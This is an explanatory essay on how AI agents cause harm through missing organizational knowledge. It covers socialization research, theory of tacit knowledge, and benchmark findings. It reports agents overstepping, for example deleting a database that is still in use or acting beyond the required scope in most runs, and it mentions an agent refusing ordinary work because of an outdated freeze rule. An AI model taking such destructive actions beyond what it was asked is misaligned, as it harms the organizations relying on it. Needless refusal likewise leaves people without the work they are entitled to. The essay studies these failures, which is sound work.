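# Errors AI agents make because nobody told them how the organization works

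## What agents are not told and how new employees find it out

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by calling tools to edit files, run commands on servers, query databases and send messages. Agents know a lot about programming and administration in general, but they do not know the particular organization they work in, and some of the damage they cause comes from this. In these cases, an agent competently carries out a reasonable instruction and causes harm because nobody told it something that every colleague knew.

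A local fact is one that holds in only one organization and that an outsider cannot infer from general knowledge. Many of the local facts that matter most concern which copy of a system is which. Production is the live system that users depend on. Staging is a copy where engineers try out changes first. A replica is a copy that stays in sync with the live data. A code freeze is a period when nobody may change a system without special approval, often around a holiday or an audit. These terms mean much the same across the software industry, but which server is production and whether a freeze is on this week are local facts.

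### "Clean up the old database"

Suppose a manager types those five words to an agent on a Thursday afternoon. The company here is invented, though there is nothing unusual about it. A colleague of two years would know the following without looking anything up:

- The company has three databases that somebody might call old. The manager means the one that the team left behind in last spring's migration.
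- That database still has one reader. The invoicing job opens it every night at two, because nobody finished moving the tax tables.
- "Clean up" means archiving the tables and switching off access for a month. Deletion comes later, if no one has complained.
- The server with "staging" in its name has held production data since an outage last year, and nobody renamed it.
- A code freeze runs until Monday because the auditors are in.
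- The backups of that server sit on the same disk as the data.
- The manager expects to see a list of the tables before anything irreversible happens. She has never said so, since every engineer on the team sends one anyway.

A stranger could understand all of this within a minute, but the colleague probably could not list it on request. Part of it is tacit knowledge, which people use in their work without having written it down, and sometimes without being able to.

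### What an agent has when a session starts

An agent can draw on what training fixed in the model and on its context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. Training ended before the session began and relied mostly on public material. The context window starts out empty. The harness, which is the software around the model, fills it, runs the model's tool calls and determines when a person has to be consulted.

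The context window usually begins with a system prompt, the standing instructions that the vendor or the company wrote for every session. The harness then adds any files it loads automatically, typically a context file such as AGENTS.md, in which developers describe a project for agents. The request follows. The model responds with a tool call, the harness runs the call and adds the result to the window, and the model produces its next step from all of that text. The agent can learn more about the company only from what its tools return or what a person types along the way. In the database example, the agent has a five-word request, perhaps a page of project notes, and a list of servers, one of them misnamed.

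Bakal (2026), in *Knowledge Activation*, calls this the last-mile problem. Models have already learned public programming interfaces, common patterns and well-documented frameworks, but more training on public text cannot supply what is private to one organization. According to Bakal, open-source projects have this problem much less, because their conventions are in the repository and the training data already contains a great deal of open-source code. Good results on public projects are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will work inside a company.

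Loading everything the company has written into the context window doesn't solve the problem either. Context windows have grown from thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process) to millions, but they are still finite, and Bakal points out that every token of company background takes up room the agent could use for the task. Developers therefore have to choose what to include. Bakal cites a study of 2,303 agent context files from 1,925 repositories, in which only 14.5% of the files specified governance or security constraints, the category that covers rules like "nothing changes until Monday" or "never touch that server." Some of the other files may come from small projects that have no such constraints, but an agent can't count on context files to include them.

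### Four states of a fact that failed to guide an agent

One item on the list is the invoicing job that still reads the old database. If the agent deletes that database, there are no invoices on Friday morning. Four different sequences of events could lead to this error.

The fact may have been *absent*, meaning nobody ever recorded it. For example, two engineers know about the invoicing job, and one is on leave.

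The missing information may have been *unfetched*, meaning a record existed but never reached the context window. A wiki page about tax tables mentioned the invoicing job in its ninth paragraph. The agent could search the wiki but never looked for "invoicing", because nothing in the task pointed to invoices.

The information may have been *dropped*. The agent read the wiki page at the start, but after several hundred tool calls the context window filled up, and the harness replaced the early part of the session with a summary that didn't mention invoicing.

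The agent may also have disregarded the information, in which case the sentence "invoicing still reads from this database, do not delete" was in its context window when it issued the delete command.

The damage is the same each time, so an investigator can't identify the cause from the damage alone, but can usually find it in the session log. The cause matters because if an agent disregarded a fact that was already written down, writing it down again doesn't fix the problem.

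Some cases fit the scheme less neatly. A page the agent has no permission to open counts as unfetched, even though more diligence would not have helped. If the wiki wrongly lists the migration as complete, the true fact is missing and a false one is in its place. "Disregarded" applies both when the agent weighed a sentence and acted against it and when the sentence sat in the context window without influencing the output, and it is not always possible to tell from a log which happened.

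### How newcomers learn an organization

New employees start with the same gap, and most of them close it. Researchers use the term socialization for the process by which newcomers learn an organization's facts, norms and expectations from the people in it. One tradition studies what employers do to bring this about. Van Maanen and Schein (1977), in *Toward a theory of organizational socialization*, provided the basis for a typology of six tactics, covering choices such as whether recruits train in a group or one at a time. Ashforth and Saks, in *Socialization tactics*, applied the typology to business school graduates, who answered questionnaires four and ten months into new jobs. Graduates of more structured programmes reported less uncertainty about their role, less stress and less intention to quit. They also reported fewer attempts to change how the job was done, and rated their own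 performance lower. Since all of this is self-reported, it is weak evidence of how many mistakes the graduates made.

An organization cannot possibly provide all the information an employee needs, so newcomers have to find some of it themselves (Wanberg and Kammeyer-Mueller, 2000). *Organizational Entry* (Louis, 1979), a theoretical paper, offers a reason why this is hard. People in a familiar setting use local meanings to interpret events. Newcomers have not yet learned those meanings and are usually unaware that they need or lack them, so they use the meanings they brought from elsewhere. A new graduate may misunderstand what "take initiative" means in an office. A newcomer who does not get an expected raise may take it personally, while an insider would probably know whether the whole company is cutting budgets.

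In Louis's account, surprise corrects newcomers' expectations. When an event contradicts what they expected, they look for an explanation, and that explanation changes what they expect next time. Insiders can help by telling them what the event meant. Louis therefore thought that secrecy among colleagues and "sink or swim" attitudes did harm, and she recommended formal buddy schemes lasting six to twelve months. She did not test the framework or the advice in her paper.

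Later work supports the point about insiders. *Reclaiming the Social in Socialization* reports that newcomers who got plenty of explanation from the people around them could test their first understandings and ended up reproducing the organization's practices. Those who got little relied more on previous experience and worked out their own practices.

Newcomers also learn different things in different ways. Morrison (1993), in *Newcomer Information-Seeking*, surveyed 205 new accountants one, three and six months into their jobs. They got technical information mainly by asking and other kinds mainly by watching. They went to supervisors for technical matters, role demands and performance feedback, but learned norms and social matters mostly from peers. The pattern held steady over the six months. At the invented company, a new engineer would ask how to archive a table, but would learn to send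 the manager a list first by seeing others do it.

*Newcomer adjustment during organizational socialization* (2007), a meta-analysis of 70 samples of newcomers, generally supported a model in which employers' tactics and newcomers' own information seeking improve clarity about the role, confidence in doing the job and acceptance by colleagues. These three outcomes in turn affect satisfaction, performance and turnover. Their correlations with information seeking were small, though, from .14 to .17, or no more than about 3% of the variation between people. One reason may be that the newcomers who ask most include the ones who are most lost. Asking questions seems to be only one of several ways newcomers adjust.

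### Newcomers in software teams

Several close studies of the process come from software companies, where newcomers do the same work that many agents now do. For *Struggles of New College Graduates in their First Software Development Job*, Begel and Simon watched eight recent graduates at Microsoft for a total of 85 hours during their first six months. The graduates could program and write design specifications. In a second paper, *Novice Software Developers, All Over Again* (2008), Begel and Simon attributed many of the behaviours they saw to newcomer socialization. In their chapter in Oram and Wilson's *Making Software* (2010), they traced many of the novices' problems to poor communication and "social naïveté". They believed that intensive mentoring in the first month gave the best results.

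Experienced newcomers have this trouble too. *Moving into a New Software Project Landscape* (Dagenais, Ossher and colleagues, 2010) reports interviews with 18 people, most of them experienced developers, who had joined 18 ongoing projects at IBM. They picked up programming languages and libraries without much trouble, but were slowed down by the product's detailed design and runtime behavior, which their teams had documented least. They also had to find out which stage of the development cycle the team was in, because that determined how sensitive their changes were. One participant was about to fix what looked like a bug when a colleague told him that the feature worked that way to comply with a standard, which he could not have known from technical skill alone.

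Small, real tasks given early helped newcomers most. One delivered a bug fix at the end of his first day. These tasks raised questions while colleagues were around to answer them and quickly correct mistakes. When another participant could not complete an assigned test, he told his mentor, who discovered that the test document was out of date. Newcomers tended not to absorb explanations that came too early. One developer heard the architecture described on his first day but understood it only weeks later, when he had code to relate it to. Where teams had kept detailed records of past bugs and their fixes, newcomers used them to work out why the code looked as it did, much as they might learn from older colleagues' stories about past problems. Records containing only "Bug Fixed" did not help them.

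Developers who asked questions in person or by phone also got useful information they had not asked for, which documents did not give them. One mentor who stopped by to answer a question would often walk the newcomer through the solution as well. The study used a small sample from one company, and the researchers warn against estimating from it how common these experiences are. However, seven participants they interviewed again recognized their own experience in the findings.

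A larger study at Microsoft had similar results. For *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams*, Ju, Sajnani and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 developers who had just changed teams or joined the company, and 15 managers whose teams such developers had just joined. Of the 61 tasks the developers described, 41 had taught them something about the team or its systems. Developers looked in the documentation first and asked people when it wasn't enough, and they found a designated mentor easier to approach than anyone else. Ten of the managers considered onboarding finished when the developer could work independently. The results of a follow-up survey were consistent with the interviews, but only 189 of 1,629 developers and 37 of 754 managers answered it.

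Learning all of this takes a long time. Ju and colleagues cite earlier research in which onboarding took more than six months, even for people who moved within the same company. *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, which uses version-control data from eight Microsoft product groups, opens by noting that new hires often take weeks or months to make a major contribution, and lists unfamiliar company processes as a possible reason.

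Rodeghero (2022) sent a survey to 1,000 Microsoft engineers who had started remotely during the pandemic, and 267 replied. Her seven rules for remote onboarding include a one-to-one meeting with every member of the team, an explanation of the organization chart, a buddy as well as a technical mentor, and a simple first task. People who share an office pick up much of this unprompted, but remote hires could not overhear it, so someone had to arrange for them to learn it.

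### Which of these channels an agent has

Bakal holds that the resemblance between agents and new engineers is "structural, not metaphorical" because both guess at a convention, get it wrong, and take up a senior colleague's time with the correction. The comparison is fair for the first day, but it does not extend to the channels through which the engineer later learns the conventions.

Of the sources new employees learn from, agents have full access only to documents. An agent with access to the wiki and the code history can read more in a few minutes than a new hire reads in a week. It can also learn from old bug reports and accounts of past outages, if it looks for them and if someone wrote more than "Bug Fixed".

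Many harnesses let an agent stop and ask the person who assigned the task a question, but the agent usually can't reach the engineer at the next desk who knows about the invoicing job. The answer comes back as a line of text, without the extra information that the developers in Dagenais and colleagues' study got from visiting someone's office. The agent is also in the position Louis described, where the request seems complete and nothing shows that information is missing.

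Agents lose the most by being unable to observe colleagues. If the accountants Morrison studied are typical, people learn norms and expectations mainly by watching their peers. An agent has none to watch and, for example, does not sit in the daily meeting where somebody mentions the auditors. A searchable chat archive makes up for a little of this, where people typed what they would otherwise have said or done.

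A company can give an agent small supervised tasks and correct it when one goes wrong. If someone types that invoicing still needs the database, the agent can take that into account for the rest of the session, much as a person would. The correction is lost when the session ends unless the harness has some form of memory or a person adds the fact to a file that the next session will load. The IBM newcomer who learned about the intentional bug still knew about it the following week. An agent, however, may complete forty small tasks for a team and begin the next knowing only what its files contain, possibly with the same access to production as a trusted engineer.

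According to Louis, new employees start learning when something surprises them. An agent can be surprised only by what its tools return. When a command fails, the agent sees an error message and can look for the cause. But when it deletes a database that is still in use, it gets the same confirmation as when it deletes one that nobody needs. If an invoicing job that uses the database fails that night, the agent's session is already over and it doesn't see the error.

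## Kinds of unwritten knowledge and which of them can be written down

The colleague in the database example knew seven things that nobody told the agent. Some would take a minute to write down, such as when the freeze ends (Monday). Others would be hard to write down because the colleague uses them without thinking of them as knowledge. Philosophers and management researchers have argued for decades about how much of their knowledge skilled people can put into words. Their answers bear on which gaps a company can close by writing and which need another remedy.

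### Knowing how and stating rules

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle separated *knowing that*, the facts and rules a person can state, from *knowing how*, which they show by doing something well. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi coined the term "tacit knowledge" and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell."

*Do we really understand tacit knowledge?* (Tsoukas, 2002) explains why Polanyi thought so. Someone hammering a nail attends to the nail and relies on the feeling of the hammer in her palm without attending to it. If she turns her attention to her palm, her aim suffers, just as a pianist stumbles if she starts watching her fingers. An expert who stops to describe the details of her skill is therefore no longer using them as she does when she performs it. Somebody else may be able to state a correct rule for the skill, but people don't necessarily learn the skill from the rule.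 For example, nobody learns to ride a bicycle from the rule that, for a given angle of imbalance, a cyclist keeps upright by steering in curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed.

Polanyi extended the point to written knowledge. Someone reading a map has to find her place on it by matching it to the buildings around her, and she would have to do the same with any other map. On this view, every written instruction depends on a reader who can tell when it applies.

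Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi were more hopeful in *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995), which popularized tacit knowledge in management. They described four ways knowledge passes between tacit and explicit forms. Apprentices pick up tacit skill by watching and practising (socialization, a narrower use of the word than in the research on newcomers). People also put what they know into words (externalization), combine explicit pieces (combination), and absorb explicit knowledge until it becomes habit (internalization).

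Their main example is a bread-making machine that the Japanese company Matsushita launched in 1987. An early prototype kneaded badly, so a software developer, Ikuko Tanaka, apprenticed herself to the head baker of a hotel in Osaka. Her loaves failed repeatedly, and neither she nor the baker could say why. Matsushita then sent engineers to knead dough at the hotel too. Tanaka eventually described the movement to them as a "twisting stretch" and told them when the propeller should turn faster or harder. The engineers added ribs inside the case to hold the dough back, and after a year of trial and error the machine reproduced the baker's technique.

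Tsoukas denies that Tanaka converted tacit knowledge into explicit knowledge. In his account, she could state the technical part of what she had learned, but the rest showed only in her bread. The phrase "twisting stretch" worked, he argues, by drawing the engineers' attention to something they might otherwise have missed. Gourlay (2000), in *On some cracks in the “engine” of knowledge-creation*, also holds that tacit knowledge stays tacit, and would rename explicit knowledge "knowledge representations". Both objections accept that the machine kneads dough, and the disagreement is about whether its ribs contain the baker's skill or replace it for one purpose. A company that only wants its agent to leave the invoicing tables alone can usually settle for a replacement.

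### Why people leave things unsaid

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) traced part of the confusion about tacit knowledge to the word "tacit", which in a dictionary describes what people do not say but which Polanyi used for what they cannot say. Collins therefore divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what stops people from making it explicit.

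*Relational* tacit knowledge goes unsaid because of the relationships between people, and they would state it if those relationships were different. *Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain, as balancing on a bicycle does. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by taking part in that society. It is difficult to write down because rules need interpreting. For example, to follow the rule "do not walk too close to others in the street", a person needs to know how close is too close in a crowd or on an empty road at night, and any further rule about crowds would raise the same problem.

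Collins thinks that Nonaka and Takeuchi dealt only with relational knowledge, which anyone could make explicit with a bit more effort. He was much less hopeful about collective knowledge. He wrote that a machine could not have it until somebody solved "the socialization problem", which he did not expect in the foreseeable future. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) argues that current agents still do not become socialized into roles, and that prompts, memory, tools and permissions keep their behaviour in place.

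Somatic knowledge matters little to an agent that edits files. Relational knowledge matters most, and its causes are the most ordinary. Collins had already identified several of these causes while studying how scientists learn to repeat one another's experiments. Collins writes that building a working laser or making a delicate measurement required enough personal contact for scientists to pass on things they did not say.

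Some knowledge goes unwritten because it is concealed. Scientists may keep the tricks of the trade to themselves, or a journal may not have room for every detail. Companies also conceal things from their agents, often for good reason. For example, a manager may know that the firm is about to sell its invoicing business and not intend to enter that into a work tool.

Another kind is mismatched salience, where two parties unintentionally leave things unsaid because they focus on different features of the same work. An experiment has countless variables that might matter. The experienced scientist does not realise that a colleague needs to be told about one of them, and the colleague does not know what to ask. At the invented company, the engineer who wrote the invoicing job thinks of the old database as where the tax tables are stored, while the manager thinks of it as an item on the storage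 bill. Scientists cleared up such mismatches by watching each other work, which an agent and its manager rarely do.

Some details are also hard to describe, so somebody has to point at them. Others go unmentioned because nobody has recognized their importance. An experimenter may do something that matters without knowing that it matters, and a visitor copies it along with everything else. Engineers who have always sent a list of tables before deleting any might leave out that step when they honestly describe how they clean up a database.

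Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, notes that Collins found relational knowledge less theoretically interesting than collective knowledge. Lynch gives it more attention because it shows how unclear the line between tacit and explicit knowledge can be. A secret, for example, is tacit only in relation to particular people and circumstances. Likewise, a freeze that is explicit to forty engineers who read about it in a chat channel may be tacit to an agent that cannot open the channel.

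### Four workplace facts

The four facts below come from the invented company. The last, which is new, is that the manager asked for the clean-up because the finance director had complained about storage costs, and she expects the bill to fall this month.

| Fact | Kind of tacit knowledge | Can somebody write it down? | Who would write it | When it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which server is production | Relational | Yes, in one line | Whoever runs the servers | At the next migration or outage |
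| Changes are frozen until Monday | Relational | Yes, with an end date | Whoever declared the freeze | On Monday |
| Engineers send a list before deleting tables | Relational, but collective in its application | The habit, yes; when to depart from it, only in part | Anyone who notices the habit | Gradually, with no clear date |
| The storage bill should fall this month | Relational, once the manager has thought of it | Yes | Only the manager | When the task ends or her priorities change |

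The identity of the production server is the easiest of these to write down and one of the more dangerous to get wrong. The record may stay true for three years and become false overnight, as it did at this company when staff moved live data onto the server named "staging" during an outage. People moving data in an outage are busy and rarely think first about updating a document. An agent that later reads the outdated record is worse off than one that has read nothing, because it has a reason not to check which server is live.

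A freeze has the opposite problem. Somebody decided on it and almost certainly announced it, but the announcement is useful for only a few days. If an engineer copies "changes are frozen" into a context file and forgets to remove it, the agent will refuse ordinary work the following week. People will then tell the agent to ignore the line, and may keep doing so during the next freeze. It makes more sense to record where the current status is kept than to record the status itself. A freeze may also have exceptions for emergencies, and deciding what counts as an emergency takes judgment that a calendar entry can't supply.

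The habit of sending the manager a list of tables before deleting them is easy to write down once somebody notices it, and a newcomer may be better placed to notice it than a colleague who has followed it for years. Knowing when to apply it is harder. Nobody sends a list before deleting a scratch table they made ten minutes ago, but they probably would if another team had started using it. A written rule could exempt scratch tables, and then perhaps tables less than a day old, but it still wouldn't fully describe what the engineers do.

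The manager's expectation is different because she may not have put it into words, even to herself, before the work began. If the agent archived every table and left the disks running, she would see the unchanged bill and realise that this was not what she meant. A good question from a colleague might have led her to state the aim earlier, which fits Tsoukas's view that talk helps people notice features of their own practice.

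### Local facts and professional convention

A company does not need to tell a model all of its unwritten knowledge. Much of what engineers take for granted is professional convention, such as backing up data before deleting it, not testing on live customers, and warning people before switching off something they use. Textbooks, forums and public code cover these rules at length, so a model may well have learned them in training. As a rough test, something is convention if a competent engineer from another firm would know it on their first morning, and a local fact otherwise.

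A missing local fact is especially harmful when it contradicts a convention. By convention, a server with "staging" in its name does not hold live data. If one does, an agent that knows the convention but not the local fact will be more confident about deleting from that server than an agent that knows neither. Louis described human newcomers making the same mistake when they applied meanings from an earlier setting.

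Business vocabulary has the same problem. Avini and Trez (2026), in *Corporate Language Model (CLM)*, give the example of a "qualified opportunity", a sales term that appears throughout general business writing, although each firm decides what it means in practice. A model would recognise the term and probably apply the general definition. Their position paper proposes an architecture to solve the problem, and both are affiliated with a company as well as a university, so the paper is better evidence of what the problem looks like than of how common it is.

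### Why procedures leave out exceptions

Ethnographers and organization researchers have long found that written procedures describe only part of the work, so giving them to an agent would leave gaps in what it knows. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (Li and Zhao, 2026) brings together several of these findings. Lucy Suchman argued in 1987 that people use plans as a resource while they act, but that plans do not determine their actions in detail. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid (1991) contrasted the canonical work described in manuals and job descriptions with the noncanonical practice people use to get the job done, and found that much of the learning happens in that practice. Julian Orr studied photocopier technicians, who diagnosed difficult machines by improvising and by telling each other "war stories" about earlier repairs, which preserved cases missing from the official documentation.

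Exceptions go unwritten partly because whoever writes a procedure describes the intended case and cannot list every way a case might depart from it. An exception also becomes visible only when somebody runs into it, and by then the procedure already exists and that person is trying to fix the problem. Li and Zhao add that employees may keep quiet about failures when speaking up seems risky or useless. They also cite work by Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson on hospitals, where front-line staff worked around problems. The workarounds let the immediate work continue but left the causes in place, so the organization learned little.

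Experienced employees can use an incomplete procedure because they have heard the stories, but an agent gets only the procedure. Li and Zhao divide what the agent lacks into four gaps.

A *boundary gap* exists when nobody has stated where a rule stops working. One example is a support policy that tells staff to show empathy before discussing a solution. It fails with a customer who has asked several times how much a refund will be and gets angrier with each kind word.

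The *runtime-value gap* occurs when everybody knows which factor matters but nobody knows its value in the present case. For example, an agent may know that freezes exist but not whether one is in effect today.

The *responsibility gap* concerns who has to find something out. The instruction "Escalate when you cannot tell what the customer needs" makes clear that the human has to work out what the customer needs, whereas "Complex cases go to a human" doesn't specify what the human should decide.

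The *learning gap* appears when an organization responds to an incident by adding another prohibition without asking whether the incident revealed a factor missing from its rules.

### Pairing a rule with a failure

Li and Zhao's remedy is a method called O-I-B-A-R, for OPEN, IS, BUT, ACTION and RESULT. It finds the factor a rule left out by comparing the rule with a case in which it failed. They work through examples from customer support and programming. The example below applies their steps to a rule that many operations teams have in some form, which is to restart a service that stops responding.

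OPEN states a judgment that could turn out wrong and the domain in which it applies. For example, "At this company, the engineer on call should restart any background service that has not responded for five minutes" is usable, while "Restarts" is only a topic.

IS records when the judgment holds. The invoicing service has frozen a dozen times during the day, and each time a restart got it working again within a minute.

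BUT records a real failure in which the same service stopped responding at 2:10 one night in March. The engineer on call restarted it halfway through the nightly invoicing run. The run started again from the beginning, and 400 customers received two invoices.

Li and Zhao require a BUT to add information beyond the opposite of the IS, which "Do not restart a service that is responding" fails to do. They write Δ for the smallest set of factors whose changed values explain why the same judgment worked in one case and failed in the other, and they look for a pair of cases with |Δ| = 1. If Δ is empty, the BUT only restates the rule. If Δ contains several factors, the analyst should split the incident into separate pairs. Here the service and the symptom were the same both times. The hour was different, but it doesn't explain the failure, because a restart at ten past two on a night without an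 invoicing run would have done no harm. The deciding factor was whether the service was in the middle of a job that it could not safely run twice.

Once the team knows this factor, its value in the next case becomes a question that someone can answer, which Li and Zhao call a suspension. "Is this service running a job that would do harm if it ran twice?" qualifies, unlike "It depends", because the job log may contain the answer. If the log doesn't have it, the agent can ask the engineer who maintains invoicing that specific question.

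ACTION is what somebody then does based on those answers. For example, if the service freezes again, the agent reads in the log that the run finished at 2:25 and restarts the service at 2:40.

RESULT is what happens next, and it determines whether and how the rule changes. If the service comes back and nobody gets a second invoice, the boundary stays where it is. If some customers do get a second invoice because the log marks the run as finished before the last batch has gone out, the factor was right and the team only needs to move the threshold, perhaps by waiting until the outgoing queue is empty. If the service comes back charging the wrong tax rate because someone edited its settings three weeks ago and it reads them only when it starts, no threshold for unfinished jobs would have prevented the error. The team then begins another round with a new factor, settings changes that the service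 hasn't loaded yet.

The freeze fits this scheme well, since the useful thing to write down is the question "is a freeze on, and who can say?" The method helps little with facts that haven't yet caused a failure. Before March, for example, the team at the invented company had no failure to enter under BUT.

Li and Zhao also consider when a team could stop looking for new factors. If T incidents in a row reveal none, then with confidence 1 − δ the chance that the next incident will reveal one is at most 1 − δ^(1/T). Sixty such incidents would put the limit at about 5% with 95% confidence. The calculation assumes that incidents are independent, conditions stay the same, and people report what goes wrong. The last assumption is the weakest. Orr's technicians told their stories among peers, whereas an O-I-B-A-R record may be dated and traceable to the person who restarted the service. If engineers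 stop reporting, the list of factors will seem complete when it is not. Li and Zhao therefore ask whether to keep the raw accounts separate from the reusable rules, and learning records separate from disciplinary ones.

The paper reports no empirical test of its method. It includes a short program showing that if a rule labels every case "applies" or "does not apply", cases where the rule is known to fail look the same as cases where someone still has to find something out. This is true by construction and, as Li and Zhao acknowledge, does not show that an agent with the richer record makes fewer mistakes. They list five hypotheses, including that the extended rule leads to fewer wrong actions in boundary cases and fewer unnecessary escalations, and sketch a study that would give people or AI systems either the original rule or the extended one. They say it would count against the method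 if, for instance, the extra structure only made rules longer or independent analysts could not agree on the factors.

### Capturing practice without writing it down

Evidence from customer support shows that people do not always have to put knowledge into words, although O-I-B-A-R assumes that somebody must. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a large American business-software company. An AI firm had used the company's past chats to train an assistant based on one of OpenAI's GPT models. The training data included the outcome of each chat and whether the company considered the employee a top performer, but no one wrote out what the top performers did differently. The assistant suggested replies and linked to internal documents during chats, and staff could ignore it.

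Staff with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth got no faster and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. With the assistant, employees two months into the job did as well as those with more than six months' experience did without it. The writing of less skilled staff also became more like that of their skilled colleagues, with similarity rising from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. These results are consistent with the assistant having learned some of the best staff's habits and passed them on.

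The company introduced the assistant in stages, and managers chose who got it when, so the estimate relies on comparing changes over time between staff who had it and staff who did not yet have it. A small pilot with random assignment gave similar results, though only 22 people in it had the assistant. When the software broke down, staff who had used the assistant for several months still handled chats faster than before they had it. This suggests that they had learned something, but these estimates are noisy.

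The study counts against the strongest version of the view that tacit skill can be passed on only through apprenticeship. It also weakens Collins's expectation that machines would not acquire skills that vary with social context. Knowing when to reassure a frustrated customer and when to ask another diagnostic question is one such skill. Tsoukas could still reply that nobody put the skill into words, because the model learned it from recorded conversations.

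But this kind of capture depends on repetition. The study had data on three million chats, and half of them fell under two topics. The assistant's builders designed it to stay silent where it had too little training data, and even when it was working normally, it made no suggestion in 30 to 40% of chats. A company might get a few dozen "clean up" requests over several years. The freeze that began on Tuesday has no past examples, and the invoicing job's dependence on the old database may appear in a single commit message. A model trained on the company's records could plausibly learn how its engineers phrase a warning to the manager, but someone still has to state a fact that occurs once, or the model needs a tool that can look it up.

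It also depends on people continuing to do the work well. The best support staff increasingly followed the assistant's suggestions, even though the quality of their chats dropped a little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no decline in the assistant itself during the study, but they warn that later versions would learn from those same chats. If top performers contribute fewer solutions of their own, the model may be less useful on new problems.

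## How agents act when their instructions leave something out

Even a company that writes down everything it can will give its agents incomplete instructions, because every instruction relies on something unstated. People constantly give one another incomplete instructions and mostly get what they wanted, but an agent given the same instructions has to fill the gaps using different knowledge than a person would.

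### How people complete an instruction

The psychologist Herbert Clark attributed much of this success to *common ground*, the knowledge and assumptions that two people share and know that they share. The manager can say "the old database" to an engineer who worked on the migration, without naming it, because they both remember the project. Clark and Edward Schaefer argued in 1989 that speakers also look for evidence of understanding, such as a nod or a sensible reply, before they carry on. If the engineer looked puzzled, the manager would probably add "the one from the spring".

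The philosopher Paul Grice described how listeners work out what a speaker means from what she says. They assume that she is cooperating and giving as much information as the purpose of the conversation requires, and they work out what she must have in mind for that to be true. Grice called such a conclusion a *conversational implicature*. For example, if a manager mentions no exceptions, the listener concludes that there are none worth mentioning.

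This inference works only if the speaker correctly judges what the listener already knows. The manager doesn't mention the invoicing job, which also uses the database, because every colleague knows about it. An agent that takes her silence to mean that nothing else uses the database reasons as Grice's listeners do but reaches a false conclusion.

### How an agent completes one

An agent fills gaps in its instructions with patterns from its training, such as what people usually mean by "clean up" and which commands engineers usually run next, and with whatever its tools happen to show, such as a server with "old" in its name. It combines the two into the most plausible interpretation and makes a tool call based on it. Later steps build on that call, and soon little in the context window shows that the choice of server was a guess.

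*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its wording and the available context together do not determine the intended actions. By this definition, the manager's five-word request can be underspecified for the agent even if it is complete for the engineer. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), developers train language models mainly to answer questions, and their ability to judge when to ask one remains underdeveloped.

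Agents often guess unstated requirements correctly. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues found that models inferred 41.1% of the requirements that a prompt left out. However, incomplete prompts were twice as likely to give worse results after a change of model or wording, with accuracy sometimes falling by more than 20%. An agent that has always followed an unwritten rule may therefore stop following it when its model or prompt is updated.

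A model can also make the same wrong guess every time. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested the common assumption that a model will give varying answers to a vague request. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 write each short program repeatedly, ran the versions on the same inputs and grouped those that behaved alike. One task asked for the maximum value in a list containing whole numbers, decimals and text. Every version Sonnet wrote returned the largest number, whether whole or decimal, but the tests required the largest whole number.

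The models settled on a single wrong reading in over 10% of the tasks in one standard benchmark and 32% in another, although researchers had assumed that both benchmarks were clearly specified. When Richter and Papadakis made the tasks in the first benchmark deliberately vague, the rate rose above 50%. These were short programming exercises without tools, so the percentages do not carry over to agents. But the finding suggests that a company cannot detect a missing fact by giving an agent the same request several times and checking whether its answers differ.

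### One operation in 32 wordings

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when such guesses change real systems. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, covers DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software. Each of its 69 task families is modelled on a documented incident, a published security flaw or the known behavior of a tool. The tasks include deleting stale branches, rolling back a release and silencing an alert.

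Each family has one environment and one correct action, and only the wording of the instruction changes, along three axes:

- *Intent* has four levels. At the clearest, the user states the action in full. The vaguer levels remove context and add hints that the system may be production.
- *Target* also has four levels, from a unique full name to phrases like "the old one" that fit several objects.
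- *Blast radius* has two levels. The operation affects either a contained system or a shared one where nobody can undo a mistake.

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 wordings per family and 2,208 in total. Ji and colleagues wrote the fully explicit wording by hand and produced the other 31 by substituting phrases. They took the axes from a standard model of access control, in which authorization depends on the action, the object, the environment and the identity of whoever is acting. They varied the first three and kept the identity the same throughout.

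The family about stale branches is an example. A branch is a separate line of changes in a code repository, and engineers usually delete it after merging it into the main version. Suppose a repository contains *login-timeout*, which somebody merged in March, and *login-retry*, a colleague's unfinished work that nobody has touched since March. The wordings below illustrate the axes.

| What changes | Illustrative wording |
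|---|---|
| Nothing: the explicit version | Delete the branch login-timeout in the test repository. |
| Intent becomes vague | Can you sort out the branch login-timeout in the test repository? |
| Target becomes vague | Delete the old login branch in the test repository. |
| Blast radius grows | Delete the branch login-timeout in the repository that all teams share. |

After each run, a program compares the environment with its earlier state and with lists of what the agent should and should not have changed. If the agent deleted only *login-timeout*, the run is a safe success. Deleting *login-retry* counts as a wrong target. Deleting every branch older than three months is overscope, which Ji and colleagues define as an action broader or more destructive than the task required. A run can involve both errors, and too sweeping a command counts as overscope even on the right object. Because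 the scoring rules are fixed, no model has to judge whether an action was safe. Ji and colleagues used a model only to classify the final messages of agents that did nothing, and a human checker agreed with it in 85 of 100 cases.

The tests covered five combinations of model and harness. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran in OpenCode and Claude Code, Codex-5.1-mini ran in OpenCode and Codex, and DeepSeek-v4 ran only in OpenCode. All five worked without asking anyone to approve individual actions.

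### How often agents overstepped

Depending on the combination, agents acted on the wrong target or beyond the required scope in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The abstract gives these figures as shares of all runs, which overstates the problem. The share of all runs, including those in which agents did nothing, was 27.0% to 46.3%.

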